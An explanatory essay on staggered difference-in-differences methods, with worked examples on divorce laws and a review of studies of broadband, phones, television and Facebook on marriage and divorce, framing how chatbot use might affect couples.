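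Suppose a chatbot adds 1 divorce per 1,000 people in a place's first year and 3 in its second, and that without it the rate would stay at 10 everywhere:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early adopter (from year 2) | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Late adopter (from year 3) | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early adopter's rate rises by 1 and the late adopter's does not change, so the estimate is 1, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, the late adopter's rate rises by 1 and the early adopter's rises by 2, so the estimate is minus 1. The second estimate is negative even though the chatbot raised divorce in the late adopter, because the chatbot's effect in the early adopter grew by more, and the comparison subtracts that growth as if it would have happened without the chatbot.

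With these two places, β is the simple average of 1 and minus 1, which is zero. The true effects in the three affected place-years are 1, 3 and 1, which average about 1.7. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) gives an example in which the second-year effect is 4 and β is minus one half, although every true effect is positive.

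This error doesn't occur if the effect stays the same from year to year, and it reverses if the effect fades. If the early adopter's effect fell from 1 to 0 between years 2 and 3, the late adopter would seem to have an effect of 2. The effect of the divorce laws seems to have faded, so using California as a comparison for states that reformed later would tend to exaggerate the effect in those states.

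### Negative and uneven weights

The same problem shows up if one writes β as a weighted sum of the true effects in each affected place and year. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille showed that, when places count equally, each weight is proportional to

1 − (share of years in which this place is affected) − (share of places affected this year) + (share of all place-years affected)

For the early adopter in year 3, this is 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6. The early adopter's year 2 gives 1/3 and the late adopter's year 3 gives 1/6. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are −1/2, 1 and 1/2, so

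β = (−1/2 × 3) + (1 × 1) + (1/2 × 1) = 0

Negative weights fall on places that adopted early, in years when most other places have adopted too.

If we add a third place that never gets the chatbot, the weights become 1/2 for each adopter's first year with the chatbot and 0 for the early adopter's second year, so β is 1. No weight is negative any more, but β leaves out the year with the largest effect. Poirier and Słoczyński (2024), in *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands*, propose a measure of this loss. When no weight is negative, it is the largest share of the affected population whose average effect is sure to equal the estimate. This share is the average weight divided by the largest weight, here (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, which corresponds to the two first years out of the three years with the chatbot.

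The share of negative weights depends heavily on which places and years are in the data. A place that had the law or technology from the start has a weight each year proportional to the overall share of place-years affected minus the share of places affected that year, so its weight is negative in years when adoption is above its average. Adding one such place to the three above gives it a weight of −0.3 in year 3, which raises the share of affected place-years with a negative weight from zero to one in six.

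Many published figures on American divorce reform come from data that Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers assembled to study suicide and domestic violence after the reforms. In *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference*, Halkiewicz (2026) used 49 states and 27 years of these data and found that 1.2 per cent of the weights were negative. According to de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, none of the weights are negative if researchers drop the states that always had unilateral divorce and keep only the first ten years. Forbidden comparisons still carry 6 per cent of the total weight in that smaller sample. The share of negative weights can be far higher in a sample that keeps the states with the oldest laws and covers more years, although the laws and their effects are the same. A tiny negative weight also adds as much to this share as a large one.

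### Methods that avoid the bad comparisons

The newer methods start by defining the effect they want to estimate for each group of adopters separately. Faletto (2025), in *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions*, gives a formal definition, which in words is

ATT(*g*, *t*) = average, over places that adopted in year *g*, of (outcome in year *t* − outcome in year *t* if they had never adopted)

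ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". In the example, ATT(2, 2) is 1, ATT(2, 3) is 3 and ATT(3, 3) is 1. After estimating each of these, researchers can average them by the number of years since adoption, or over all affected places and years. They choose the weights themselves instead of using the ones the regression produces.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna estimate each ATT(*g*, *t*) directly. For places that adopted in year *g*, they calculate how much the outcome changed between the last year before adoption and year *t*. They then subtract the change over the same years in places that never adopted, or in all places that had not adopted by year *t*. With the third place in the data, the method gives the correct answer, 3, because the early adopter's rate rises by 3 between years 1 and 3 while the unaffected place's rate stays the same.

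Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham arrive at the same estimates with a regression. An ordinary event study uses the same coefficients for early and late adopters. Sun and Abraham showed that if the effect differs between the two groups, the coefficient for one year also picks up effects from other years. They instead estimate a separate coefficient for each combination of adoption year and years since adoption, then average these coefficients. They compare adopters with places that never adopted or, if there are none, with the last places to adopt, using only the years before those places adopted.

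For each pair of consecutive years, De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille compare places that adopted a law or technology between the two years with places that had it in neither. They can also compare places where the law or technology ended with places that had it in both years, so the method would suit a chatbot that some countries blocked for a time. These comparisons give the immediate effect of a change. To estimate later effects, the two economists extended the method to follow each place from the year before its first change and compare it with places that started with the same exposure and have not changed yet.

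The imputation method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Jann Spiess fills in the missing counterfactual. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the place and year constants using only observations from before adoption and from places that never adopt.
2. Add the constants together to predict what each affected place's outcome would have been without adoption.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual outcome, and average the differences.

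The first step leaves out affected observations, so a growing effect in one place cannot distort the prediction for another. The method uses all the years before adoption as its baseline, whereas Callaway and Sant'Anna use only the last one. A longer baseline often makes estimates more precise, but if two groups of places are slowly drifting apart, it also includes more of the drift. A short baseline is worse if people change their behaviour just before adoption, for instance by delaying a divorce until an easier law takes effect.

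Jeffrey Wooldridge showed that an ordinary regression can also work if it has a separate effect for each combination of adoption year and calendar year. Faletto points out that this can mean estimating so many effects from so few places that some estimates are very imprecise. His method uses machine learning to merge effects that appear to be equal.

### What happened with the divorce laws

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille ran several of these methods on Wolfers's divorce data. The table gives the average effect over the year of the law and the next seven years, in divorces per 1,000 people:

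| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolfers's regression | 0.200 | 0.056 |
| Event study with a separate effect for each year | 0.249 | 0.106 |
| Imputation | 0.198 | 0.129 |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.185 | 0.107 |
| The same, with state trends | 0.219 | 0.096 |

The paper reports this as an increase of 20 per cent, but the unit is divorces per 1,000 people, so the increase is only about 4 per cent.

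The estimates agree closely, and the two economists concluded that the event study was fairly robust. Wolfers had already allowed the effect to vary with the time since a state adopted the law, which removes the worst of the problem. The remaining contamination from other years was small, and the 19 states that never adopted the law during the period provided plenty of valid comparisons. Adding a trend for each state, the choice on which Friedberg and Wolfers differed, also made little difference. However, the new methods estimate the size of the effect less precisely. Their standard errors are roughly twice Wolfers's, and two of the five estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

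In *Testing Sign Agreement*, Kim (2026) tested whether the true effect changed direction. With Sun and Abraham's method, the estimates start at 0.30 in the first two years, fall to 0.14 by years 7 and 8, and turn negative from year 9, reaching −0.58 from year 15 onwards. Every version of Kim's test rejected, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that the true effects in all eight periods have the same sign. Rasul's selection effect is one possible explanation for the change in sign.

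The test shows that the change in the estimates' sign is larger than chance would explain, but it is valid only if parallel trends held for more than 15 years. It also relies on the states that never reformed as the comparison, and Wolfers's long-run estimate was no longer significantly negative without them. The evidence is therefore stronger for the early rise than for the later fall.

*Targeted Feasible Generalized Least Squares* (Chaudhuri, 2026) compared seven methods on the same data. The point estimates were again similar, but their precision differed. A state's divorce rate is strongly correlated from one year to the next, so the year just before the law is a better guide to what would have happened without it than an average of the previous decade. Chaudhuri's own method uses this correlation. The confidence intervals from the imputation method were between 4 and 83 per cent longer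 than those from Chaudhuri's.

All these re-analyses weight states by population and measure the effect in points, as Wolfers did, so they leave Lee and Solon's main objection unanswered. The newer methods fix the choice of comparison states, but they cannot show whether the result would hold if California were left out or the effect were measured in logarithms.

### Few places and unreliable standard errors

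In Chaudhuri's data, ten groups of states adopted unilateral divorce, and four of those groups had only one state. Standard errors for the imputation method are commonly calculated from how far each state's effect is from its group's average. When a group has only one state, that difference is zero, so the state seems to add no uncertainty. This may be why the imputation method's estimate for the first year of the law looked so precise in the earlier survey. Single-state groups also caused a problem for Kim when using the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by redrawing the sample many times. A redrawn sample can leave out a single-state group, which makes that group's effect impossible to estimate.

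More elaborate methods can be less reliable. Chaudhuri simulated data with 50 places and 20 years and tested hypotheses that were true by construction. A correct test rejects these 5 per cent of the time. The imputation method and Chaudhuri's own method rejected them 5 to 7 per cent of the time. A recent method that is highly efficient in large samples rejected them 24 to 35 per cent of the time, because its standard errors were far too small. A researcher who used it on American states could easily find an effect of chatbots that did not exist.

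The ordinary regression can also be unreliable when every weight is positive. Halkiewicz points out that uneven weights may move β only slightly away from the average effect, but that this distance can be large compared with the standard error. In data on minimum wages in 2,284 American counties, no weight was negative, but he calculated that in the worst case a nominal 5 per cent test would reject a true hypothesis at least 12.5 per cent of the time. He could not reach a conclusion for the Stevenson–Wolfers data, because with only 49 states his estimate of how the effects varied was too noisy.

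### How much can earlier trends show?

Every method above still requires parallel trends. An ordinary event study is a poor check for them because the contamination that Sun and Abraham describe also affects its estimates for the years before the change. Those estimates can differ from zero when trends are parallel, or equal zero when trends are not. The newer methods have their own checks, which avoid this problem.

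A valid test of earlier trends can still miss a drift that biases the estimate. Suppose that divorce rates in two groups of states drift apart by 0.03 per 1,000 people each year, for reasons unrelated to the law. Over the five years before the law, the gap grows by 0.15. If the standard error is 0.10, that change is not statistically significant and the data pass the test. Eight years after the law, the drift has added another 0.24, about as much as the estimated effect of unilateral divorce. The economist Jonathan Roth showed that such tests often miss drifts large enough to matter, and that keeping only the studies that pass can make the remaining bias worse.

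Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed replacing the pass-or-fail test with a calculation of how far the groups would have to depart from parallel trends to overturn a result. Suppose the largest departure from one year to the next before the law was 0.05. If the groups could drift apart by that much again every year, the possible error would be 0.15 after three years and 0.25 after five. Ignoring sampling error, an estimate of 0.25 in the third year would still imply a positive effect, but the same estimate in the fifth year could be entirely drift. The researcher can then repeat the calculation with half or twice as much drift.

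By the same arithmetic, a drift of less than 0.04 a year would be enough to produce Kim's estimate of −0.58 after 15 years. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found only small differences in the ten years before the laws, which is evidence against a drift that had already started but does not rule out a drift that began later.

### Exposure that varies in amount

States either have unilateral divorce or they don't, but people can use a chatbot for ten minutes a week or three hours a day. Replacing the on-or-off variable in the regression with the average amount of use in each place, to account for this, can reverse the sign of the estimated effect even if every place starts at the same time.

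Suppose that average use rises from nothing to two hours a week in region M and to one hour in region L. Each hour adds 1 divorce per 1,000 people in M and 3 in L, perhaps because more of L's users have troubled marriages. Divorce then rises by 2 in M and by 3 in L. The regression divides the difference in the changes by the difference in use:

β = (2 − 3) ÷ (2 − 1) = −1

Chatbots raised divorce in both regions, but the estimate implies that each hour of use prevents a divorce. Negative weights are also more common with this kind of exposure. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 4,605 of the 10,077 effects had a negative weight in a study of how the number of local newspapers affected voter turnout in American counties.

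Assuming ordinary parallel trends would not prevent this error, because that assumption covers only what would have happened without chatbots. To treat the difference between M and L as the effect of an extra hour, a researcher must also assume that L would have responded to two hours as M did. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna call this stronger assumption "strong parallel trends". Data from before chatbots cannot test it, because they don't show how either place responds to chatbot use. The assumption is least plausible where people choose how much to use a chatbot for reasons connected with their relationship.

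Researchers can avoid the assumption by comparing places whose exposure changed with places that started at the same level and stayed there. This works for import tariffs, because a reform usually leaves the tariffs on some products unchanged. Chatbot use is more like rainfall, which is never exactly the same in one place two years running. Researchers can instead use places where exposure barely changed, but then they must decide how small a change to treat as no change. When de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille wrote their survey, no method could handle the combination of continuously varying exposure, effects that build up over time, and no unchanged places.

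### When everyone adopts within a few years

The American re-analyses relied on a comparison group of nineteen states without unilateral divorce. Studies of chatbots are unlikely to have a similar group of regions that never take them up. Suppose that a third of regions take up chatbots in 2023, a third in 2024 and the rest in 2025. The last group can serve as a comparison in 2023 and 2024, but from 2025 onwards no unaffected region remains. The newer methods can therefore estimate only the average effects on the first group in 2023 and 2024 and on the second group in 2024, which cover at most two years of use.

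Divorce lags too far behind separation for this comparison to work well. If the lag is about four years, as in Australia, a couple who separated in 2024 because of a chatbot might not appear in divorce records until 2028. A two-way fixed effects regression on data up to 2028 would still produce an estimate, but for the later years it could only compare affected regions with each other. Dates of separation would be more useful than dates of divorce, because more of the response would fall within the two years when affected regions can be compared with unaffected ones.

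After that, only differences in the amount of use remain. Suppose the divorce rate rises by 0.2 per 1,000 more in regions where people average two hours of use a week than in regions where they average one. If each hour has the same effect, chatbots added 0.4 in the heavy-use regions and 0.2 in the light-use ones. If the first hour has no effect, they added 0.2 in the heavy-use regions and nothing in the light-use ones. If the first hour lowers the rate by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2, chatbots lowered the rate by 0.1 in the heavy-use regions and by 0.3 in the light-use ones. All three cases produce the same difference of 0.2, because the constants for each year absorb any change common to all regions. Without a region where nobody uses chatbots, the data can show that heavy use leads to more divorce than light use, but not whether chatbots raised or lowered divorce overall.

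## What studies of broadband, phones and television found about marriage and divorce

Studies of broadband, mobile phones and television are the closest precedents for measuring how chatbots affect couples. Those technologies spread as companies chose where to build networks and people chose to buy, and chatbots are spreading in much the same way. A divorce law, by contrast, takes effect for everyone in a state on a fixed date. The main difficulty in the technology studies is that places that adopted a technology early already differed from other places, often in ways that also affect marriage.

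### Broadband and first marriages

Bellou (2013), in *The Impact of Internet Diffusion on Marriage Rates*, asked whether home broadband led more young Americans to marry. She measured exposure by the number of residential high-speed lines per 100 people in each state, which rose from an average of 0.9 in 2000 to about 14 in 2005. Her outcome was whether a person had ever married, taken from a government survey of about 180,000 white people aged 21 to 30. The data covered 1990 to 1995, when almost nobody had broadband at home, and 2001 to 2006. Her regression included state and year fixed effects, as in the studies of divorce law, and controlled for wages, schooling, the ratio of men to women and other local conditions.

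Each extra broadband line per 100 people was associated with a rise of 0.53 percentage points in the share who had ever married, or 0.75 points when the model included a separate linear trend for each state. At 0.53 points per line, the 14 lines per 100 people that states had gained by 2005 correspond to a rise of 7.4 points, or 13.5 per cent of the 1990 share. An instrumental-variable estimate was 1.2 points per line, which corresponds to an increase of about 30 per cent. The published article's range is 13 to 33 per cent.

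Bellou's "marriage rate" is the share of young adults who had ever married, rather than the share who married in a given year. It fell from 54.8 per cent in 1990 to 41.2 per cent in 2006, and she found that broadband slowed the fall. Her estimate comes only from differences between states, so to get a national figure she had to assume that the first broadband line per 100 people had the same effect as the fourteenth.

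### Telephones in 1955 as an instrument

Broadband grew fastest in densely populated, well-educated states with many high-tech firms, and marriage may have been changing there for other reasons. Bellou therefore used the number of home telephones per 100 families in 1955 as an instrument for broadband. That number ranged from 40 in Mississippi to 121 in New Jersey.

An instrument has to meet two conditions. It must shift exposure, which economists call relevance, and it must have no connection with the outcome except through exposure, which they call the exclusion restriction. Data can confirm the first condition. In Bellou's case, a state with ten more telephones per 100 families in 1955 had about 0.8 more broadband lines per 100 people by the end of her period. The estimate then comes from a division:

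effect of exposure = (difference in the outcome linked to the instrument) ÷ (difference in exposure linked to the instrument)

Suppose the share of young people who had ever married fell by 1 percentage point less in states with ten more telephones. Dividing that 1 point by 0.82, the more exact figure for broadband lines, gives 1.2 points per line, which matches Bellou's estimate. Her actual calculation pools several years but works the same way.

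No data can prove the exclusion restriction. States with many telephones in 1955 were richer and less rural, and many still are. Bellou answers that the state constants remove such lasting differences. But if marriage fell more slowly after 2000 in richer states, perhaps because couples there already married late and had less room to delay, that difference would appear in her estimates as an effect of broadband. She also tried two other instruments, the share of households on farms in 1930 and the share with piped water in 1960, and got very similar results. All three measure how prosperous and urban a state was decades ago, so they probably share this flaw.

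Bellou also ran falsification tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. She related the growth of broadband from 2000 to 2005 to changes in marriage between 1990 and 1995, which it cannot have caused. The estimate was 0.13 points per line and not statistically significant. She also found nothing for divorce, births, college education or the sex ratio in those years. However, the standard error on the marriage estimate was 0.53, the same size as her main estimate, so the test could easily have missed a false effect that large.

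Her main standard errors may also be too small, because, like Wolfers's, they treat each state's results in different years as independent evidence.

The larger of the two estimates is hard to believe for another reason. Bellou calculated that one extra line per 100 people raised home internet use in this age group by 1.2 percentage points. If it also raised the share who had married by 1.2 points, there was one extra married person for every extra internet user. This is possible, because some people who already had dial-up may have gained from a faster connection, but it is a very strong effect. The larger estimate also implies that without broadband only 24 per cent of the group would have married by 2006. Bellou's projection, based on how fast marriage declined from 1974 to 1990, is 36 per cent, which is much closer to the 34 per cent implied by the smaller estimate.

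### Internet access and divorce

The economist Todd Kendall compared the number of divorces per married woman in each American state with the share of households that had internet access, using data from four years between 1998 and 2003. When he controlled only for the year, 10 percentage points more access was associated with a divorce rate 11.6 per cent lower. The association disappeared when he also controlled for lasting differences between states. Richer states had both more internet access and less divorce, which explains the first result.

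Kendall then ran 512 regressions, one for every combination of nine sets of control variables, and none showed a statistically significant effect. In the median regression, a 10-point increase in access was associated with about 4 per cent more divorces. In the regression that came closest to significance, the increase was 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.5 per cent fewer divorces to 19 per cent more. Because the interval is so wide, these results do not rule out an effect as large as that of the unilateral divorce laws, about 4 to 7 per cent.

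He also followed 43,552 married couples through a household survey for about a year. With controls, couples who had internet access were no more likely to divorce or separate than couples without it. In 2003, couples in which at least one partner went online daily were less likely to divorce or separate than other couples with internet access. Before adding controls, the gap was 0.35 percentage points, which is large given that an average of 0.95 per cent of all couples in the survey divorced or separated in a year. The gap probably reflects which couples went online daily. The survey stops following people who move house, which divorcing couples often do. It recorded divorces for 0.59 per cent of couples, compared with 1.91 per cent in the state records.

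In China, researchers found a statistically significant effect, but a very small one. Zheng, Duan and Ward (2019), in *The effect of broadband internet on divorce in China*, used figures for Chinese provinces from 2002 to 2014. They estimated that the number of divorces grew by 0.008 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in broadband subscribers. A doubling of subscribers would therefore add 0.8 per cent if each extra 1 per cent of the starting number adds the same amount, or about 0.6 per cent if the effect compounds:

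2^0.008 ≈ 1.006

With compounding, even a hundredfold increase in broadband subscribers would raise divorce by less than 4 per cent, so broadband can't explain much of the steep rise in Chinese divorce that prompted the study.

Zheng and colleagues also found support for the result using instrumental variables. The effect was larger in provinces with less education and in provinces where incomes were growing faster. The income pattern is a reason for caution, because rapid economic change could increase both broadband use and divorce. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the internet spread information about divorce. *Internet Use and Better-Informed Divorce in China* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found an association between internet use and divorce in both survey and provincial data, and also examined this explanation. If it is correct, the internet may have helped unhappy spouses to leave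 without making anyone's marriage worse.

### Mobile coverage and remarriage

A later study of American counties, covering 2008 to 2015, also examined mobile networks. It measured exposure by the share of households with broadband and by whether at least four companies sold mobile data plans in the county. The outcomes were the share of the population who were married and the share who were divorced or separated. Across all counties, broadband had no clear association with either outcome.

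In rural counties, high broadband access was associated with a share of divorced or separated people 0.14 percentage points higher than low access, and having four or more mobile companies was associated with a share about 0.1 points higher. But in counties in the largest metropolitan areas, high broadband access was associated with a divorced or separated share 0.44 points lower and a married share 0.76 points higher.

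It would be a mistake to conclude that broadband made city marriages safer. As with Gruber's census figures, the result also depends on remarriage. Suppose that 1.4 per cent of married people divorce each year and 6 per cent of divorced people remarry. Ignoring deaths, the divorced share of everyone who has ever married settles at

1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 6) = 18.9 per cent

If phones raise the divorce figure to 1.6 per cent and the remarriage figure to 7.5 per cent, the divorced share settles at 1.6 ÷ 9.1, or 17.6 per cent. More people divorce each year, but fewer are divorced at any one time because they remarry sooner.

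The study contains some evidence for this. In a wholly metropolitan state, high mobile coverage was associated with a 0.67 percentage point higher share of ever-married people in a third or later marriage, against an average of about 5.6 per cent. Bellou's work has the same ambiguity. She found that people who had ever married were more likely to be currently married where broadband had spread, but acknowledges that either lasting first marriages or faster remarriage could explain this.

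The county figures have other weaknesses. The number of phone companies is a poor measure of how much people use their phones. Most of the marriage figures are five-year averages, which makes it hard to tell when any change happened. No yearly county figures exist from before the survey began, so nobody can check whether the figures for city and rural counties were moving in parallel before then.

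### Facebook membership

Joining Facebook is a personal decision, unlike living near a phone mast, which is mostly an accident of geography. In *Social network sites, marriage well-being and divorce* (2014), Valenzuela, Halpern and Katz related the spread of Facebook between 2008 and 2010 to divorce rates in American states. Divorce rose more where Facebook grew faster, even after they controlled for permanent differences between states and for changing economic and social conditions. According to Boston University's *Published study finds social media souring marriages*, a 20 per cent increase in a state's Facebook users was associated with a 2.18 per cent higher divorce rate.

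The university's article warns against treating this as cause and effect. People whose marriages are failing may join Facebook to find old friends or new partners. The data also cover only three years, during and just after a severe recession that affected some states much more than others. In a survey that was part of the research, users of social networks reported less happy marriages and more thoughts of divorce, but this result has the same selection problem.

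### Soap operas in Brazil

Viewers cannot choose when a broadcast television signal reaches their area. In *Television and Divorce*, Chong and La Ferrara (2009) used the expansion of Rede Globo, a network with a virtual monopoly on Brazilian soap operas, whose signal reached different municipal areas in different years. They combined the arrival dates with the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991, and controlled for permanent differences between areas and for local conditions that changed over time. The share of women who were separated or divorced rose after the signal arrived.

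Globo, not its viewers, chose when the signal reached each area, and a commercial network has good reason to go first to large and prosperous areas. Brazil also legalised divorce in 1977, between the first two censuses. The new law applied everywhere, so a constant for each census year would remove its average effect. But if city dwellers used the law more than villagers did, and Globo had reached the cities first, the comparison would count part of the law's effect as an effect of television. The censuses were about ten years apart, so the two effects are difficult to separate by timing. The signal also carried news and advertising, so the comparison measures the effect of receiving Globo as a whole, not of the soap operas alone.

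### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In June 2009 MTV introduced *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers. In a 2015 article, the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded that it had reduced teenage births, by an estimated 4.3 per cent (Kearney and Levine 2016). Although the study concerns births rather than break-ups, the argument that followed shows how difficult it can be to establish parallel trends when a whole country gets something at once.

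Kearney and Levine had no unaffected areas for comparison, because every part of the country could watch the series from the same date. MTV was already more popular in some local television markets than in others, so they used its ratings from before the series began as an instrument for how many people watched the series. Births fell faster after June 2009 where MTV had been more popular, and Kearney and Levine attributed the difference to the series. A study of ChatGPT would have a similar problem, since most countries got access at the same time.

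Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, reproduced the original results but argued that births had not been following parallel trends across the markets. Between about 2007 and 2009, births were falling more slowly among Black teenagers and faster among Hispanic teenagers in markets where MTV was popular. The estimated effect shrank when they allowed births to respond differently to unemployment, or to follow a different trend, depending on a market's racial and ethnic mix. They also ran placebo tests using false, earlier start dates for the series, and some of those dates produced an apparent effect.

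Kearney and Levine (2018) pointed out in their reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, that the trends for white teenagers did look parallel, and that white teenagers accounted for much of the overall effect. The result for white teenagers disappeared only when the critics gave each market its own trend. Kearney and Levine argued that, with just 24 quarters of data, such trends leave too little variation to measure an effect. They made a similar argument against the racial and ethnic controls, which are closely related to MTV's earlier ratings. Friedberg and Wolfers had also disagreed about local trends.

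Kearney and Levine reported their own placebo test, which used a false start date at the beginning of 2008. The estimate was −1.3, compared with −3.6 for the real date, and it was not statistically significant. But its standard error was 1.7, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −4.6 to 2.0. That interval includes −3.6, so the test cannot rule out a bias as large as the whole estimated effect.

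They also reprinted 18 of the critics' earlier placebo tests, which use false dates and allow each market a curved trend. The real date gives a figure of −1.59 on the scale used in those tests. Three of the 18 false dates give a figure further from zero, two negative and one positive. The tests are not independent because they use overlapping years, but they suggest that a difference of this size between markets is not especially unusual.

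Kearney and Levine had supported their explanation with tweets and internet searches, including tweets from viewers who said the series made them want to use birth control. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner looked at the same kind of data but included periods without new episodes, and the association became statistically insignificant or negative. The series may well have had some effect, but the birth data do not distinguish a 4 per cent drop very clearly from ordinary differences between television markets.

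### Smartphones and partnering

The most convincing comparison uses the period from June 2007 to February 2011, when Americans could buy an iPhone only through the phone company AT&T. The phone was much more useful where AT&T had mobile broadband, so Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, compared births in places with different AT&T coverage, after reweighting the places to make them more alike. They estimated that the spread of the iPhone explains 33 to 52 per cent of the decline in births per woman aged 15 to 44.

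Mobile coverage is usually better in cities, where births may have been falling for other reasons. Myers and Hooper tested this by repeating the analysis with the coverage of two other companies, Verizon and Sprint, before 2011. This coverage did not predict a fall in births, as it should have if births had been falling wherever mobile networks were good. Some other feature of the areas AT&T served could still explain the result, but only if Verizon and Sprint areas did not share it.

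Births are only indirect evidence about couples, because a couple could have fewer children and stay together. National surveys on time use and sexual behaviour were consistent with the iPhone reducing time spent with others in person, increasing pornography use and making sex less frequent. Any of these could make it harder to form or keep a relationship.

*Disengaged* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) examines how much the decline of marriage contributed to a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the share of young American men without a college education who were working or looking for work. Married men are 8 to 11 points more likely than single men to be in the labour force, and the share of these young men who were married fell by about 10 points. The decline of marriage therefore accounts for about 1 point, or a third, of the fall.

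To test whether phones affected marriage, the Institute for Family Studies' *Is High-Speed Internet the Reason You're Not Married?* compared cities and their surrounding areas by how much 4G coverage each had by 2013. Among men who came of age after 4G arrived, those without a college education were less likely to be married in areas that got it early, but graduates showed no such pattern. This is evidence against causes that would affect everyone in an area, such as expensive housing, but not against those that mainly affect less educated men, such as a loss of factory jobs. Many of these men may also marry later, in which case 4G would have delayed their marriages rather than prevented them.

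In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) found that mobile coverage lowered teenage births in the United States and teenage conceptions in England and Wales. The British result makes it less likely that American welfare or contraception policy explains the American one. The instrument that predicts fewer teenage births also predicts more teenage suicides, and Hudson and Moscoso Boedo see both as results of teenagers moving their social lives onto phones. However, an instrument that predicts several seemingly unrelated outcomes may reflect some wider local change. For example, some research on teenage births uses rugged terrain as its instrument because hills make networks more expensive to build, but hilly areas also tend to be more remote, which could affect young people in many ways besides slow internet.

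### Judging the estimates by their size

As a check on these results, the table shows what they imply for a doubling of exposure, assuming that effects compound. The two rows on online dating come from *What Happens When Dating Goes Online*.

| Exposure | Change in divorce for 1% more exposure | Change in divorce for a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadband subscribers, Chinese provinces | +0.008% | +0.6% |
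| Facebook users, US states | +0.11% | +8% |
| Online dating on desktops, US counties | +0.50% | +41% |
| Online dating on apps, US counties | −0.33% | −20% |

A 41 per cent increase from doubling visits to dating sites is hard to believe, since it is several times the effect of the unilateral divorce laws. The estimate may be reasonable for small changes in visits in the counties where the instrument affected them, but still be a poor guide to the effect of doubling them everywhere.

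Some estimates fail this kind of check. Bellou found that a 1 percentage point rise in the use of online dating was associated with a 7.8 point rise in the share of young people who had ever married. Each extra user can marry only one other person, so the extra users can account for at most 2 of those points. Either something else was increasing marriage in the states where online dating grew, or the survey, which covered about 3,000 people nationwide each year, was too small to measure the use of online dating state by state.

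Where the differences in exposure come from matters more than how complex the statistics are. The state of a couple's marriage can affect whether they join Facebook, but it didn't affect where AT&T had coverage. Myers and Hooper could also test whether city life explained the lower births, because Verizon and Sprint coverage would then probably have predicted lower births too. None of the American studies of internet access and divorce has such a strong check. The evidence that phones reduced births is therefore better than the evidence that any of these technologies changed the divorce rate.

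### Why marriage and divorce can rise together

Economists often describe finding a partner as a search in which single people meet possible partners from time to time and marry the first one who is good enough. The internet makes it easier to meet people, which increases the chance of finding someone acceptable. It also gives people a reason to be more selective, because they can expect to meet someone else soon. Married people keep meeting possible partners too, and some leave their spouses.

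The table gives an invented example in which every possible partner has a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A married person leaves only for someone who scores at least 10 points more than their spouse.

| | Before the internet | Easier to meet people | Easier to meet people, much higher standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible partners a single person meets per year | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
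| Lowest acceptable score | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| Chance that a single person marries in a year | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Average score of a spouse | 80 | 85 | 92.5 |
| Possible partners a married person meets per year | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that someone with an average spouse leaves in a year | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |

In the second column, marriage and divorce both rise, although the average couple is better matched than before. Divorce rises because married people meet four times as many alternatives, which outweighs the smaller share of them that are an improvement. In the third column, people have become so selective that both marriage and divorce fall, as they did with dating apps between 2017 and 2023.

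People who expect to find another partner easily may marry with less thought, or may put off having children or giving up a job for the family. These choices make a later divorce more likely. But private messages make affairs easier to hide, so fewer marriages may end because a spouse finds out.

A technology can reduce marriage even if it doesn't introduce people to each other. If games, videos and messages make being single more enjoyable, a partner has to be better to be worth marrying. If single people in the example still meet one possible partner every two years but raise their standard from 60 to 85, their chance of marrying in a given year falls from 20 to 7.5 per cent. This could be why Bellou found more marriage where home broadband spread, while Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found less where 4G arrived early.

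## How chatbot use could change whether couples stay together

Phones and broadband affect couples largely by connecting them to other people. A chatbot can also give advice, provide company and draft paperwork, so it could affect a relationship in ways that have no close parallel in the earlier studies. The table lists the main ways chatbot use could affect couples.

| Channel | Likely effect on break-ups | When it would appear |
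| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided advice hardens a quarrel | More | Separations within weeks or months, divorces a year or more later |
| Advice helps a couple make up | Fewer | Gradually, as couples get through quarrels that would have ended things |
| An AI companion competes with a partner | More if it replaces the partner, fewer if it meets a need the partner can't | Over months or years |
| People stop asking a partner for time and help | Probably more | Slowly, over years |
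| Legal information and paperwork get cheaper | More divorces, but few extra separations | Within a year or so, then fading |
| Single people find partners more easily | Unclear, because couples may match better but married people also meet more alternatives | New marriages first, divorces years later |

Timing could help researchers tell these channels apart. If chatbots mainly make paperwork easier, divorces would rise first, and separations might not rise at all. If one-sided advice matters most, separations would rise first. More than one channel can also affect the same couple. For example, a husband might use ChatGPT to soften a message in March and look up custody rules in June.

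### How common the relevant use is

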